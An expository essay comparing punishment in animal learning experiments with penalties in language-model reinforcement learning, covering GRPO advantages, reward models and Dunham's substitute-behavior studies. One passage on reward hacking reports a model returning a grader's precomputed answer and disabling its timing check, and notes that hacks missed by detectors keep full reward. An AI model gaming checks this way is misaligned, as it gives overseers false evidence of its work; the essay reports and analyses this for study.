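# Punishing Animals and Penalizing Language Models: What Replaces a Suppressed Behavior

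## Punishment in the animal laboratory and penalties in reinforcement learning

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a consequence that makes the act it follows less frequent. A rat that earns food by pressing a lever will press less once the presses also bring shocks. Developers of large language models use a procedure that looks similar. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well. Developers can penalize a habit they dislike, such as cheating on programming tests, by subtracting points each time it appears. Both procedures target one act without determining what the animal or model will do instead. The rat will still do something for the rest of the hour, and the model still has to produce some answer to the prompt. This raises the questions of what replaces the suppressed behavior and whether anyone can predict it.

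A substitute behavior is an act that becomes more frequent because another act has become less frequent. A shocked rat may spend much of its time grooming, but the grooming is a substitute only if the rat groomed less before the shocks began. So before punishment or penalties begin, an experimenter needs to measure the baseline rate of the other acts as well as the one that is supposed to stop.

In *Punishment*, a 1963 address to psychologists, Solomon used two runway experiments to show how little a punishment procedure specifies about what an animal should do. In the first, the experimenter shocks a rat from the moment the start gate opens until it reaches a goal box, and the rat learns to run. In the second, a hungry rat has already learned to run for food. The experimenter removes the food and electrifies the alley and the goal box, and the rat learns to stay where it is. The first procedure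 specifies the act that ends the shock, while the second specifies only the act that brings it on, so the rat can avoid the shock by doing anything in the start box.

### Punishment, reinforcement and extinction

Reinforcement is a consequence that follows an act and makes it more frequent. Psychologists call reinforcement or punishment positive when it adds something and negative when it takes something away. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) classifies a shock or a puff of air that follows a response as positive punishment, and a loss of money as negative punishment. A penalty in machine learning is a deduction, so it is more like a loss of money than a shock.

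In extinction the experimenter stops the reward. Pressing declines, as it does under punishment, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference, according to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, is that pressing the lever produces nothing in extinction, whereas under punishment it still produces food, along with a shock.

The definition of punishment also requires that the consequence depend on the act. A shock that arrives regardless of what the animal does can frighten it into pressing less, which looks like punishment to an observer. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, separated the two effects in eight mice. Each mouse alternated between two levers in five-minute turns, and both levers delivered food at unpredictable intervals. On one lever, every eighth press also brought a half-second shock. The apparatus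 recorded the times of those shocks and replayed them during the mouse's next turn with the other lever, whether or not it was pressing, so each lever came with the same number of shocks on the same timetable. Over three days the mice cut their pressing on the lever whose presses caused the shocks, and showed no drop in preference for the other. But Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that fear does contribute, mostly early in training, when an animal may freeze and do less of everything, and that it fades as the animal learns which act is responsible.

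The phrase "negative reinforcement" has different meanings in the two fields. In psychology it means strengthening an act by removing or preventing something unpleasant. For example, a rat that can stop a shock by pressing a lever will press it more in future. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the phrase for nearly the reverse in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. In their experiments, a wrong answer earns a reward of −1 and training makes that answer less probable. They call this procedure negative sample reinforcement, but a psychologist would call it punishment. *ResRL* (2026) follows their usage.

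### Thorndike's reversal and the competing-response theories

The idea that punishment reverses the effect of reward goes back at least to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who proposed in 1913 that a connection between a situation and a response grows stronger when something satisfying follows and weaker when something annoying follows. By 1932 he had given up the claim about weakening. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) quotes his later conclusion about such a connection, that "punishing it weakened it little or not at all." That sentence would be a contradiction under the modern definition, by which a consequence counts as punishment only if it makes the act less frequent. Thorndike and Church used the word for the procedure, whatever its effect, so they could ask whether it worked.

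Estes (1967) points out in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* that the studies behind Thorndike's retraction used almost no pain, and that the "punishment" was usually just a signal that the answer was wrong. In his own experiments, published in 1944, Estes gave rats electric shocks for pressing a lever. The rats reliably pressed less, and stronger shocks reduced pressing further and for longer.

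The retraction left unexplained why a punished act becomes rarer if an annoying consequence does not weaken it. Several theorists answered that another act becomes stronger and displaces it. Edwin Guthrie wrote in 1935 that punishment works by "forcing the animal or the child to do something different". In his example of a dog learning to jump through a hoop, a blow to the front that makes the dog back away will stop the jump, while a blow to the rear that makes it leap forward may encourage it. O. Hobart Mowrer proposed in 1947 that after a few shocks, the sensations of starting to press the lever become frightening. Breaking off the movement relieves the fear, and the relief reinforces breaking off. On this account, punishment is negative reinforcement of whatever the animal does instead. Church counted six hypotheses in circulation by 1963 and observed that every major theorist had used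 more than one.

Competing-response theories are appealing because they predict which act will replace the punished one. According to these theories, the punished act declines only if a particular other act gains strength, either the movement that the shock provokes or the one that brought relief. Under Thorndike's 1913 law, punishment just weakens the punished act. Other acts may increase to fill the time, but the punishment doesn't determine which ones.

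Estes thought the competing-response account was the weak part of most theories of his day, including his own earlier one. He argued that nobody had based it on direct observation of an animal learning the competing act, and that attempts to identify the act had mostly failed. The timing also looked wrong, because strong shock suppresses a response quickly, whereas teaching an animal a specific avoidance response with similar shocks is often slow and difficult. In his replacement theory, pain inhibits the motivation that supports food-seeking, so lever pressing declines whether or not a competing act appears. He accepted that animals sometimes learn to avoid but denied that suppression depends on it. That seems to me a fair reading of the evidence he had, but counting lever presses can't settle whether he was right.

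 Someone has to record the other acts as well, as the psychologist Dunham later did with gerbils.

Sometimes the experimenter provides an alternative to the punished behavior. Solomon describes a 1943 experiment in which John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once the animals had stopped, the experimenters opened a new route to food, and the animals never went back to the old one. Solomon adds that many of the experiments in which the effect of punishment wore off had given the animal no other way to get food.

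### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs in a given situation, and reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities.

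Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to train language models with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt several times, often eight or sixteen, and a program or another model gives each response a reward. The trainer then computes each response's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average reward. It changes the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, then repeats the process with new prompts and the updated model. The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) omits that division, as does the variant that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*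 (2025) calls Dr. GRPO.

Because the advantage is a difference, the reward's sign carries no information. Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The table gives the advantages, without the division, under four ways of scoring those answers.

| Scoring rule | Rewards | Group average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for the right answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
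| The same rewards, each lowered by 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Wrong answers cost a point | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Only the fourth answer draws a penalty | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |

Whether a "negative reward" makes a response less likely depends on what the other responses earned, so lowering every reward by one does not change training. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the right answer becomes more likely and the wrong answer less likely. These changes are the same size if the right answer earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1.

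Under the third rule, the gap between right and wrong is twice as wide, so the advantages are twice as large. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on simulating online shoppers, works through the same pair of reward sets and gets advantages of about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure in both cases. It concludes that zero and negative penalties are interchangeable in GRPO as long as the ranking of the rewards stays the same. That is true when there are only two reward levels, but with three or more, the spacing between them also matters.

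The fourth rule is closest to what developers do when they penalize a particular behavior. The penalty lowers the fourth answer's advantage from −0.25 to −1 and raises the advantages of the other three. The right answer goes from 0.75 to 1, and the two ordinary wrong answers go from −0.25 to 0, so training no longer pushes them down. In general, subtracting λ from the reward of one response in a group of G raises the advantage of every other response to that prompt by λ/G, whether it is good or bad. (With the division, the right answer's advantage falls instead, from 1.73 to 1.41, but the ordinary wrong answers still rise to 0.) Where the probability goes after that depends on a separate formula for the downward push.

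A penalty can also have no effect. If all four answers receive it, their rewards fall by the same amount and the advantages don't change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often all the responses in a group get the same reward when only two rewards are possible. If a share p of responses earns the higher reward, this happens in a group of size G with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, and the model then learns nothing from that prompt. Across some 215,000 mathematics problems, they put the share of such groups at 44 percent when the group size is eight. By the same formula, if a model shows an unwanted behavior in 95 percent of its responses and only the penalty makes rewards differ, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no exception to learn from. A well-established behavior is therefore hard to reduce with a penalty,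 at least at first.

The indifference to constants is older than GRPO. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits Ronald Williams with the proof, from 1992, that subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The reason is short: probabilities sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, and a constant multiplied by zero contributes nothing. (Machine-learning papers call the constant a "baseline", which has nothing to do with the rate of an act before punishment.)

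The proof assumes that the model learns from responses it has just produced. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that when training reuses responses from a different policy, shifting the comparison level changes the result and acts like an added pull towards the responses in the data. Constant shifts in reward also affect methods that learn to estimate how valuable each situation is and choose actions from that estimate. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), such systems explored more when all rewards were lowered by a constant and less when they were raised.

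None of this has a close counterpart in the animal laboratory, where the absence of a stimulus is a meaningful baseline. Solomon's working definition of a punishment requires that the subject reject it when the alternative is no stimulus at all. Withholding food from a rat is a different experiment from giving it food and a shock. In GRPO with two grades of response, withholding a point and deducting one can be the same operation, in which case extinction and punishment are no longer distinct. Gregory and colleagues remark that reinforcement-learning models often treat punishment as the negative counterpart of reward. They doubt that this is true of mice, but it is true by construction for a language model.

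### Reward models and reward hacking

For mathematics or code, the scores can come from a program that checks the answer or runs tests. For a story or a piece of advice, developers often use a reward model, which is a second model trained to score responses. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response people preferred. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between the two predicts the preference. Because only the difference matters, these scores have no natural zero either.

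Both sorts of scorer only approximate what the developers want, so a model can learn to earn high reward without doing what they intended, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A scorer compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training then doesn't favor the proof. Reward models can be swayed by surface features that tended to please human raters, such as length or an authoritative tone. Automatic checkers are less susceptible to such features but check very little. In one case from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write fast graphics-processor code. Its code found and returned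 the correct answer that the grading program had already computed, and disabled the mechanism that would have let the grader measure the real running time.

When no single incident reveals a hack, Baldo and colleagues check whether the reward model's score keeps rising while performance on a separate benchmark falls. A developer who finds a hack can add a penalty for it, but this requires a detector, meaning any program, probe or judge model that decides whether the penalty applies. The penalty therefore depends on the detector's verdict rather than on the behavior itself. A hack that the detector misses keeps its full score, and its advantage over the group average rises whenever another response in the group is penalized.

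## Gerbils, rats and pigeons punished for one of several available acts

Most experimenters who punished a rat for pressing a lever counted only the presses and did not record what the rat did instead. Philip Dunham, a psychologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, thought this practice had kept the competing-response theories from being tested. In *Punishment: Method and Theory*, Dunham (1971) separated the theories' claim that another act increases while the experimenter punishes the first from their claim that this increase causes the punished act to decline. An experimenter who recorded the other acts and found no increase could reject both claims. But researchers had usually seen only that the punished act disappeared, and inferred that a competing act had replaced it.

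If the competing act is one the shock provokes, such as biting, an observer can test the theory by timing the act and checking whether the animal spends more time on it. Mowrer's version is harder to test because relief from fear rewards the competing act, and nobody can observe that relief directly. An increase in almost any act would therefore fit his version.

### Timing every act in the session

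Dunham's alternative was to put an animal in a chamber with several things to do and time how long it spends on each. Dividing that time by the length of the session gives each act's share. Dunham illustrated this with an imaginary Mongolian gerbil that spends 60 percent of each session shredding paper, 30 percent eating and 10 percent drinking. Gerbils do all three without training. Once the shares are steady, the experimenter has a baseline for every act and can begin punishing one.

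The shares of time in a session add up to 100 percent, so when an animal spends less time on one act, it must spend more on something else, even if that is only sitting still. It can divide the freed time in different ways. If punishment stops the gerbil from eating, the gerbil could spread the spare 30 percent over shredding and drinking, or spend all of it on one of them.

Shock itself also makes gerbils bite and chew the bars of the grid floor, so an experimenter who wants to know how they spent the time freed from the punished act has to record biting as well.

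Punishing one act also gives the animal a reason to do the others. If eating brings shocks, then the longer the gerbil shreds paper, the longer it goes without a shock. The same is true of drinking, or of anything else except eating. Dunham built his two rules on this observation:

- The act that shock follows most often, or soonest, falls below its baseline and stays there.
- The act that most often goes without shock, or goes without it for longest, rises above its baseline and stays there.

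Under the rule for the rising act, only one act increases, but when only eating brings shocks, every other act is safe. Dunham predicted that the most probable unpunished act, the one the animal does most, would increase because the animal has had the most experience of doing it without being shocked. For example, a gerbil that shreds for many minutes and drinks for one has had far more of this experience with shredding than with drinking.

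An act that the shock provokes has a different advantage, because it comes just after a shock, when the next one may be furthest away. Dunham pointed to a 1967 experiment in which Morse, Mead and Kelleher shocked monkeys at fixed intervals, whatever the monkeys did. The monkeys bit a rubber tube after each shock, and they bit it more over extended training. On Dunham's account, biting increased because it reliably came at the start of a safe period. His rule therefore depends on both how often an act is safe and how long the safety lasts, and these can favor different acts.

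### Pigeons that pecked beside the key

The research began with an accidental observation. In 1969 Dunham, Mariner and Adams were studying pigeons that pecked a key for grain, which arrived at unpredictable intervals. Some pecks missed the key and hit the wall next to it. When the experimenters began to punish pecks on the key, the pigeons pecked the key less often and the wall more often.

Dunham inferred that an unpunished act can increase during punishment even when the shock does not provoke it, since the pigeons were already hitting the wall before the shocks began. The substitute was almost the same movement as the punished act, but aimed at a different target. An experimenter who counted only key pecks would have concluded that punishment had worked and missed that the pigeons were still pecking.

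### Two rats with a lever and a drinking tube

Dunham next wanted two acts that would each take up a lot of time. Rats that press a lever for food pellets on an unpredictable schedule will drink far more than usual if they have a water tube, a condition called schedule-induced polydipsia. He trained two rats for an hour a day until they were drinking to excess, then began shocking one for pressing the lever and the other for drinking. Each shock was 0.2 milliamperes and lasted half a second. He kept it mild because he could not record the acts that a stronger shock might provoke.

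The punished act decreased immediately in both rats. The other act was disrupted at first but then rose above its baseline. Dunham found the rat punished for pressing especially surprising, because it was already drinking abnormally large amounts before the shocks and then drank even more.

Dunham then removed the shocks for 14 sessions before switching which act brought shocks for each rat. The results were much the same, except that the second rat's drinking increased when pressing brought shocks but did not consistently exceed its baseline. Dunham suggested that this rat may already have been drinking about as much as it could. The unpunished act clearly rose above baseline in three of the four tests.

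Swapping the punished act strengthened the design because each rat showed what happened when either act was punished. But the experiment recorded only two acts, leaving one unpunished alternative, so it could not show how an animal chooses among several. It also could not rule out that shock agitates a rat and increases everything it is not punished for.

During the 14 sessions without shock, both the previously punished act and the unpunished one rose above their earlier levels. Neither was being suppressed, so neither rise can have been a substitute for the other. A rise above an earlier rate is evidence of substitution only if it occurs while the other act is reduced.

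### Nine gerbils in three groups

The third experiment, which Kennedy Muyesu-Kaisha Munavi carried out in Dunham's laboratory, came close to the imaginary one. Nine gerbils each spent half an hour a day in a small chamber with food, a drinking tube and adding-machine paper to shred. An observer behind one-way glass timed how long they spent on each activity. The gerbils were given 80 percent of their usual food over the day before each session and no water outside the sessions. They spent about 25 of the 30 minutes on the three activities, with the most time on shredding and the least on drinking.

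Munavi assigned the gerbils at random to three groups of three and punished each group for a different act. The shock was again 0.2 milliamperes for half a second, given as soon as the gerbil began the punished act and then every two seconds until it stopped. Gerbils punished for eating could make up the missed food an hour after the session, so their total daily intake did not vary with the shocks.

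Punishment suppressed the target act in all nine gerbils. In each, exactly one alternative act rose above its baseline, which counts against the idea that shock simply increases all unpunished activity.

| Punished act | Most common alternative at baseline | Act that rose in each gerbil |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Shredding | Shredding, shredding, shredding |
| Shredding | Eating | Grid biting, grid biting, grid biting |
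| Drinking | Shredding | Shredding, shredding, grid biting |

The gerbils punished for shredding are the most informative group. Eating was their next most common act, and they were hungry, but none of them ate more than before. Instead, they bit the bars, which they had begun doing only because of the shocks, so a list of their behavior before punishment would not have included the substitute.

The records of grid biting are incomplete, however. Dunham did not know in advance how gerbils would react to this shock, and the observer began timing the biting only after the first four animals had completed their first session of punishment. Those four have no first-session figure, and none of the nine has a measured baseline. Describing the biting as "above baseline" therefore assumes that gerbils rarely bite a floor that has never shocked them, which is a reasonable assumption.

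### Why the timing counts against competing responses

The punished act fell quickly, while the substitute was disrupted at first and then rose slowly. If the substitute's rise had caused the decline, it should have come before the decline or at least kept pace with it, so Dunham concluded that the increase could not explain the suppression. Estes had made a similar argument from timing by comparing separate experiments, whereas Dunham could see both changes in the same gerbil.

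Grid biting began with the first shocks and disrupted all the other acts, but only the punished act stayed suppressed. In some gerbils biting then faded, and the punished act still did not return. These results weaken one possible defense of the competing-response theories. A defender could argue that biting displaced the punished act at first, since a gerbil cannot eat while biting the bars, and that shredding took over later. The fading also contradicts theories that treat the shock-provoked act as the competitor, which predicted that biting would grow stronger with training. Biting did grow stronger in the three gerbils punished for shredding, so those cases fit such theories better.

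The experiment cannot exclude a competing act that nobody timed. The gerbils' recorded acts left about five minutes of each baseline session unaccounted for, and a brief movement away from the food might be enough to interrupt eating. Mowrer's theory remains possible in this form, but only because it does not specify which movement to look for. The timing does show fairly convincingly that the visible substitute that eventually filled the session did not stop the punished act.

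That agrees with Estes, though the results fit his own replacement theory less well. In the broader form of that theory, shock inhibits appetites in general. But the gerbils punished for eating kept drinking their usual amount, and Dunham reported that only the punished act was lastingly inhibited. If shock does inhibit appetites, the effect must be much narrower than Estes supposed.

Dunham proposed instead that animals inhibit acts that predict shock and become more inclined towards acts that predict its absence. This is close to Thorndike's 1913 law. The substitute act gains strength separately from the decline of the punished act, because no shock follows it.

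### A constant share of the remaining time

Dunham's 1972 study of rats, *Some Effects of Punishment upon Unpunished Responding*, produced a different rule. When punishment suppressed one act, each remaining act kept a constant share of the time available to it.

If the time available means the part of the session that the punished act does not occupy, an act that filled half of that time before the shocks will still fill half of it afterwards. The act increases because there is now more time available. If p is an act's share of the session at baseline, and the punished act's share falls from s to r, then the act's new share is p × (1 − r)/(1 − s). Every unpunished act grows by the same factor, so the ratios between them do not change.

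The imaginary gerbil in the table shows how this differs from the 1971 prediction, assuming that punishment eliminates eating and that the gerbil's other two recorded acts fill the time.

| Act | Share at baseline | If only the most probable alternative rises | If each act keeps its share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Eating | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Drinking | 10% | 10% | 14% |

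Both rules predict that shredding will take up most of the spare time, but their predictions for drinking differ. In the actual experiment, the gerbils punished for eating drank no more than usual. This favors the 1971 rule only weakly, because the difference between 10 and 14 percent of a half-hour session is a little over a minute, and a gerbil can drink only a limited amount however much time it has.

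The rules' predictions differ more clearly when shredding is punished. With the imaginary gerbil's figures, the constant-share rule would raise eating from 30 to 75 percent of the session and drinking from 10 to 25 percent. In the three real gerbils, neither act exceeded its baseline. The rule also cannot account for grid biting, because it predicts that an act that takes up no time at baseline will still take up none when another act is punished.

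One could save the rule by subtracting the time spent biting from the session, so that eating and drinking keep their shares of the time left. That may be true, but the rule would then describe only how the lesser acts divide the remaining time, and it would not predict biting, the main substitute.

The two rules also imply different reasons for the increase. In the 1971 account, the substitute increases because it is safe from shock, so the shocks help strengthen it. Under the constant-share rule, the shocks only free up time, which the animal divides among its other acts in the same proportions as before. An experimenter could test these explanations by taking the paper away from one gerbil and shocking another for shredding it. If only spare time matters, both gerbils' other acts should change in the same way, apart from any biting that the shock provokes.

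### How predictable the substitutes were

For five of the nine gerbils, the substitute was the unpunished act that had been most common at baseline. These were all three gerbils punished for eating and two of those punished for drinking. Guessing at random among three alternatives would identify the substitute correctly for five or more gerbils about one time in seven, so this is not strong evidence that the most common unpunished act replaces the punished one.

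Knowing that shocked gerbils bite the floor only partly explains which act replaced the punished one. It accounts for the group punished for shredding, because biting was then the most probable act left. For the other six gerbils, it leaves two possible replacements, and Dunham accepted either as consistent with his rules. The amount of biting in the early sessions did not reliably predict which act would increase. One gerbil punished for eating bit the grid more than it shredded at first, but then it stopped biting and shredded more than it had at baseline. Dunham acknowledged that a more critical test would need better measurements of how often each act went without shock, and for how long.

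All three gerbils punished for eating chose the same substitute, and so did all three punished for shredding. If each animal had picked at random from its three alternatives, at least two of the three groups would have been unanimous only about one time in 29. This suggests that the substitute depends in a regular way on the species, the chamber and the punished act, even though nobody had a rule that could reliably predict it. With only three animals in each group, however, a single gerbil can turn a regularity into an exception, as the third one punished for drinking did.

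In 1978, Dunham published another paper on changes in unpunished responding, and the psychologist Herring wrote a two-page reply, *Comments on paper by Dunham* (1979). Herring cites a 1978 experiment in which punishment suppressed licking and lever pressing to different degrees. Such differences complicate Dunham's 1971 rules, which use the frequency and timing of shock, and his constant-share rule, which uses time. None of these rules accounts for how easily punishment suppresses a particular act.

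The order in which acts normally occur may matter as well. Dunham suggested in 1971 that the dependence of one act on another could affect how an animal adjusts, and a 1982 study examined sequences of acts. Baseline rates don't show whether one of two equally common acts usually follows the punished act, in which case the animal may have less occasion for it when the punished act stops. The two rats' drinking is a possible example, since it became excessive only because they were working for food pellets. The first rat drank more, although one might expect a rat that stops pressing to drink less because it earns fewer pellets, even with more time to drink.

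## Relapse, contrast and aggression after punishment

Dunham's gerbils had only a few things to do, but a punished person can also leave, hit back or wait until the punisher has gone. Murray Sidman, an American psychologist who had studied avoidance and punishment in the laboratory and worked with autistic people, thought these reactions made punishment a bad basis for treatment or teaching. He made this case in *Coercion and Its Fallout* (1989) and condensed it in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (1993).

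Sidman starts from the claim that punishment stops behavior without teaching anything in its place. He writes that some neglected disabled children discover that injuring themselves brings attention. If a therapist stops the self-injury with shocks, the child still has no other way to get attention. Sidman thought such children often relapsed, usually after moving to another agency, so the first therapist did not have to deal with the relapse.

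He argues that the effect of punishment wears off unless the punishment is extremely strong, and that strong punishment causes other problems. People learn to escape or avoid it, often in ways that the punisher did not intend. His example is the Code of Hammurabi, under which a physician whose patient lost an eye would lose an eye too. The rule may have made physicians more careful, but it also gave them a reason to refuse the sickest patients. People and places that signal punishment become unpleasant in themselves, so pupils drop out of school and children leave home early. Those who cannot get away eventually retaliate. The punisher also learns to punish more, because he is rewarded when punishment works, even briefly.

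Sidman accepted punishment in emergencies but objected to it as a general method. He believed laboratory research supported him, but he chose not to review the experiments in this paper. His examples, such as vandalized schools and high staff turnover, come without figures or comparison groups, so they make the side effects of punishment plausible but can't show how common those effects are.

Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, checked five of Sidman's concerns against the available data. These were temporary suppression, signals for punishment becoming punishing themselves, escape and avoidance, aggression, and retaliation. Fontes and Shahan called the concerns reasonable but found no strong evidence that the problems are inevitable, long-lasting or specific to punishment. A side effect can be real without having any of these properties, so the finding is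 compatible with much of what Sidman observed, but it weakens his claim that coercion defeats itself in the long run even when it achieves its immediate aim.

### How long suppression lasts

Whether suppression is temporary depends heavily on the strength of the punishment. *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência* (Azevedo, 2018), a doctoral thesis on punishment in rats, describes a 1961 experiment in which Nathan Azrin and William Holz tested shocks of up to 180 volts. Stronger shocks suppressed responding more, and responding recovered with weak and moderate shocks but not with those above 90 volts. Solomon likewise thought that varying the intensity alone could produce anything from a brief dip in responding to complete suppression. Sidman had made an exception for extremely strong punishment, so he and his critics largely agree on this point.

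A shock that starts strong suppresses behavior more than one that reaches the same strength in small steps. In 1959 Azrin found that pigeons whose shocks had increased gradually kept pecking even when every peck produced a 120-volt shock, which was strong enough to cause extreme physical reactions.

A 2022 experiment let rats choose between two acts, only one of which brought shocks. One group received shocks of a constant, moderate intensity, with breaks between rounds of punishment. For the other two groups, the shocks began weak in each round and grew stronger from session to session, and only one of these groups had breaks. Punishment moved the rats towards the safe act, and shocks that were moderate from the start moved them further than shocks that began weak and rose. The breaks made little difference. Some evidence suggested that experience of strong shocks made weak ones more effective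 later.

Strong shock may make animals more sensitive to later weak shock only if their own behavior caused the strong shock. Rats that had learned to take cocaine nearly stopped when each dose brought shocks that rose from 0.1 to 0.9 milliamperes. Afterwards, a shock of 0.1 milliamperes, which had no effect at first, was enough to reduce their drug-taking. Equally strong shocks that came regardless of what the rats did had no such effect.

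Punishment's reputation for being temporary comes partly from Estes's 1944 experiments, in which he stopped rats' food and added shocks. The shocks made the rats give up pressing a lever sooner, but pressing increased again when the shocks ended. Azrin and Holz suggested in 1966 that the shocks might have served as a signal. The rats got no food while they were getting shocks, so they could have taken the end of the shocks as a sign that food was available again. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research for behavior therapists, Shahan, Sutton and colleagues found in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (2023) that shock suppressed behavior mostly by being unpleasant, and that only one small group treated it as a signal. If that holds for Estes's rats, pressing increased again because the punishment itself had been removed.

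Recovery is not specific to punishment, however. An act that disappears because it no longer earns food can return too.

### Conditioned suppression and escape

In conditioned suppression, a signal for shock reduces behavior that neither causes nor prevents the shock. For example, a rat pressing a lever for food will press less during a tone that comes before each shock. This differs from punishment, in which the animal's behavior causes the shock.

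Punishment and conditioned suppression are easy to confuse, because a punished animal is often surrounded by things that predict shock. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* describes a computer task that separates them. People earned points with either of two responses. One response also produced a signal followed by a loss of points, while the other produced a different signal and no loss. Shifting away from the response that led to losses would indicate punishment, while seeking fewer points whenever the danger signal was showing would indicate conditioned suppression. Participants could sometimes activate a shield that prevented the loss, which let the researchers measure avoidance too. The researchers concluded that people who were insensitive to the punishment had failed to learn which response caused it.

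To test whether fear explains why a punished rat stops pressing a lever, experimenters usually add a second lever that never brings shock. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that when rats also press the safe lever less, they freeze and show other signs of fear. Experimenters can also punish rats for pressing a lever but not for lifting it. Fear of that part of the chamber can't explain why the rats then give up only pressing.

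This fear reduces safe acts too, so it hinders substitution while it lasts. That may partly explain why the substitutes in Dunham's experiments rose only after a delay. The fear fades with training, which fits Fontes and Shahan's doubt that the side effects of punishment have to last.

Most of these experiments cannot test Sidman's prediction that punished animals will leave, because the chamber has no exit. Escape might replace a punished act, but only in a procedure that allows it.

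### Aggression and retaliation

Shock made Dunham's gerbils bite the floor, and it makes two rats in the same cage fight. Psychologists call this fighting pain-elicited aggression. The shocked animal attacks whichever animal is near, even though that animal did not cause the shock.

Shock can also suppress the aggression that it provokes. In a 1971 experiment, according to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *Elicitation and punishment of intraspecies aggression by the same stimulus*, shocks made pairs of rats fight, and further shocks that followed the fighting reduced it. According to the website's summary of Azrin's 1970 paper, *Punishment of elicited aggression*, monkeys bit less as the shock for biting became stronger. The shocks that provoke attacks arrive regardless of what the animal is doing, while those that suppress attacks are given in response to them. The suppression may not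 last, since Behaviorist Book Club also describes a 1969 experiment in which rats resumed fighting when the punishment for it ended.

So painful punishment does cause aggression, though an experimenter can do something to stop it. All of these experiments used shock, so they don't show whether a painless punishment, such as a loss of points, has the same effect.

The rats attacked each other, which is different from retaliating against the punisher. In *Countercontrol*, Spencer, King and colleagues use the psychologist B. F. Skinner's term for such retaliation. Countercontrol is a response to someone else's attempt at control that helps a person avoid or escape the unpleasant conditions the controller creates. They say the concept has been little used despite Skinner's concern about it. The usual animal experiments provide little evidence about retaliation, because a rat in a chamber can't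 retaliate against a person when a machine delivers the shocks. The weak support that Fontes and Shahan found for Sidman's claim may therefore reflect a shortage of research as much as evidence against it.

### Punishment contrast

Punishing an act in one situation sometimes makes the same act more frequent in another, an effect called punishment contrast. In 1962 Brethower and Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck for food in two alternating situations, then shocked them for pecking in only one. Both birds then pecked more in the situation without shocks.

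Spare time can't explain this result, though it might explain the one with the gerbils. Pecking less in the punished situation gave the pigeons no extra time in the safe one, where the rules for earning food had not changed. Dunham's constant-share rule therefore doesn't apply. His 1971 idea that safe acts gain strength fits better, although he applied it to different acts within one situation.

Contrast also appears when animals work to avoid something unpleasant rather than to earn food. In a 1972 experiment, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, rhesus monkeys pressed a bar to avoid shock in two alternating situations. When presses in one situation also brought punishing shocks, the monkeys pressed less there and more in the other.

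In *Schedule interactions involving punishment with pigeons and humans*, Crosbie and colleagues (1997) tested how general the effect was. Their three experiments included 20 punishment conditions, which used either shock or, as a painless alternative, a fine. A signal marked which situation was in force in some conditions but not others, and some conditions had a blackout between the two situations. The researchers held the rate of reward for the unpunished behavior constant, so changes in that rate could not explain changes in how often the behavior occurred.

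Unpunished responding rose (contrast) in only four of the 20 conditions. In nine it fell along with the punished responding (induction). It fell less consistently in three more and did not change in the remaining four. Contrast appeared consistently only when signals marked the two situations and the subjects had never been shocked before, and it diminished as the punishment continued. Induction occurred with every combination of conditions the researchers tried.

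Fear explains some of this pattern. Without a signal, a pigeon can't tell the safe period from the dangerous one, so it has reason to respond less in both. But induction also occurred when signals distinguished the situations, and when the punishment was a fine. Crosbie and colleagues concluded that no existing theory of punishment contrast could explain their results.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala and its reversion* (2021), eight rats pressed two levers for food in alternating five-minute periods, and every tenth press on one of them brought a shock. Over six sessions, pressing on the punished lever fell and then recovered slightly, while pressing on the safe lever rose. The rise could be contrast, but the rats may have been recovering from an early fright or getting better at the task. Only a comparison group that never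 received shocks could rule out these explanations.

A punished act may be replaced by more of the same act elsewhere, but this is not the usual outcome. In Crosbie's experiments, a general reduction was about three times as common, counting the three less consistent cases.

### Resurgence when the replacement is punished

Resurgence is the return of an earlier behavior when its replacement is no longer rewarded or is punished. The usual experiment has three phases. An animal first earns food with one act. The experimenter then stops the food for that act and rewards a different one. In the last phase, the experimenter stops rewarding the replacement too, and the animal often goes back to the original act, even though it still earns no food.

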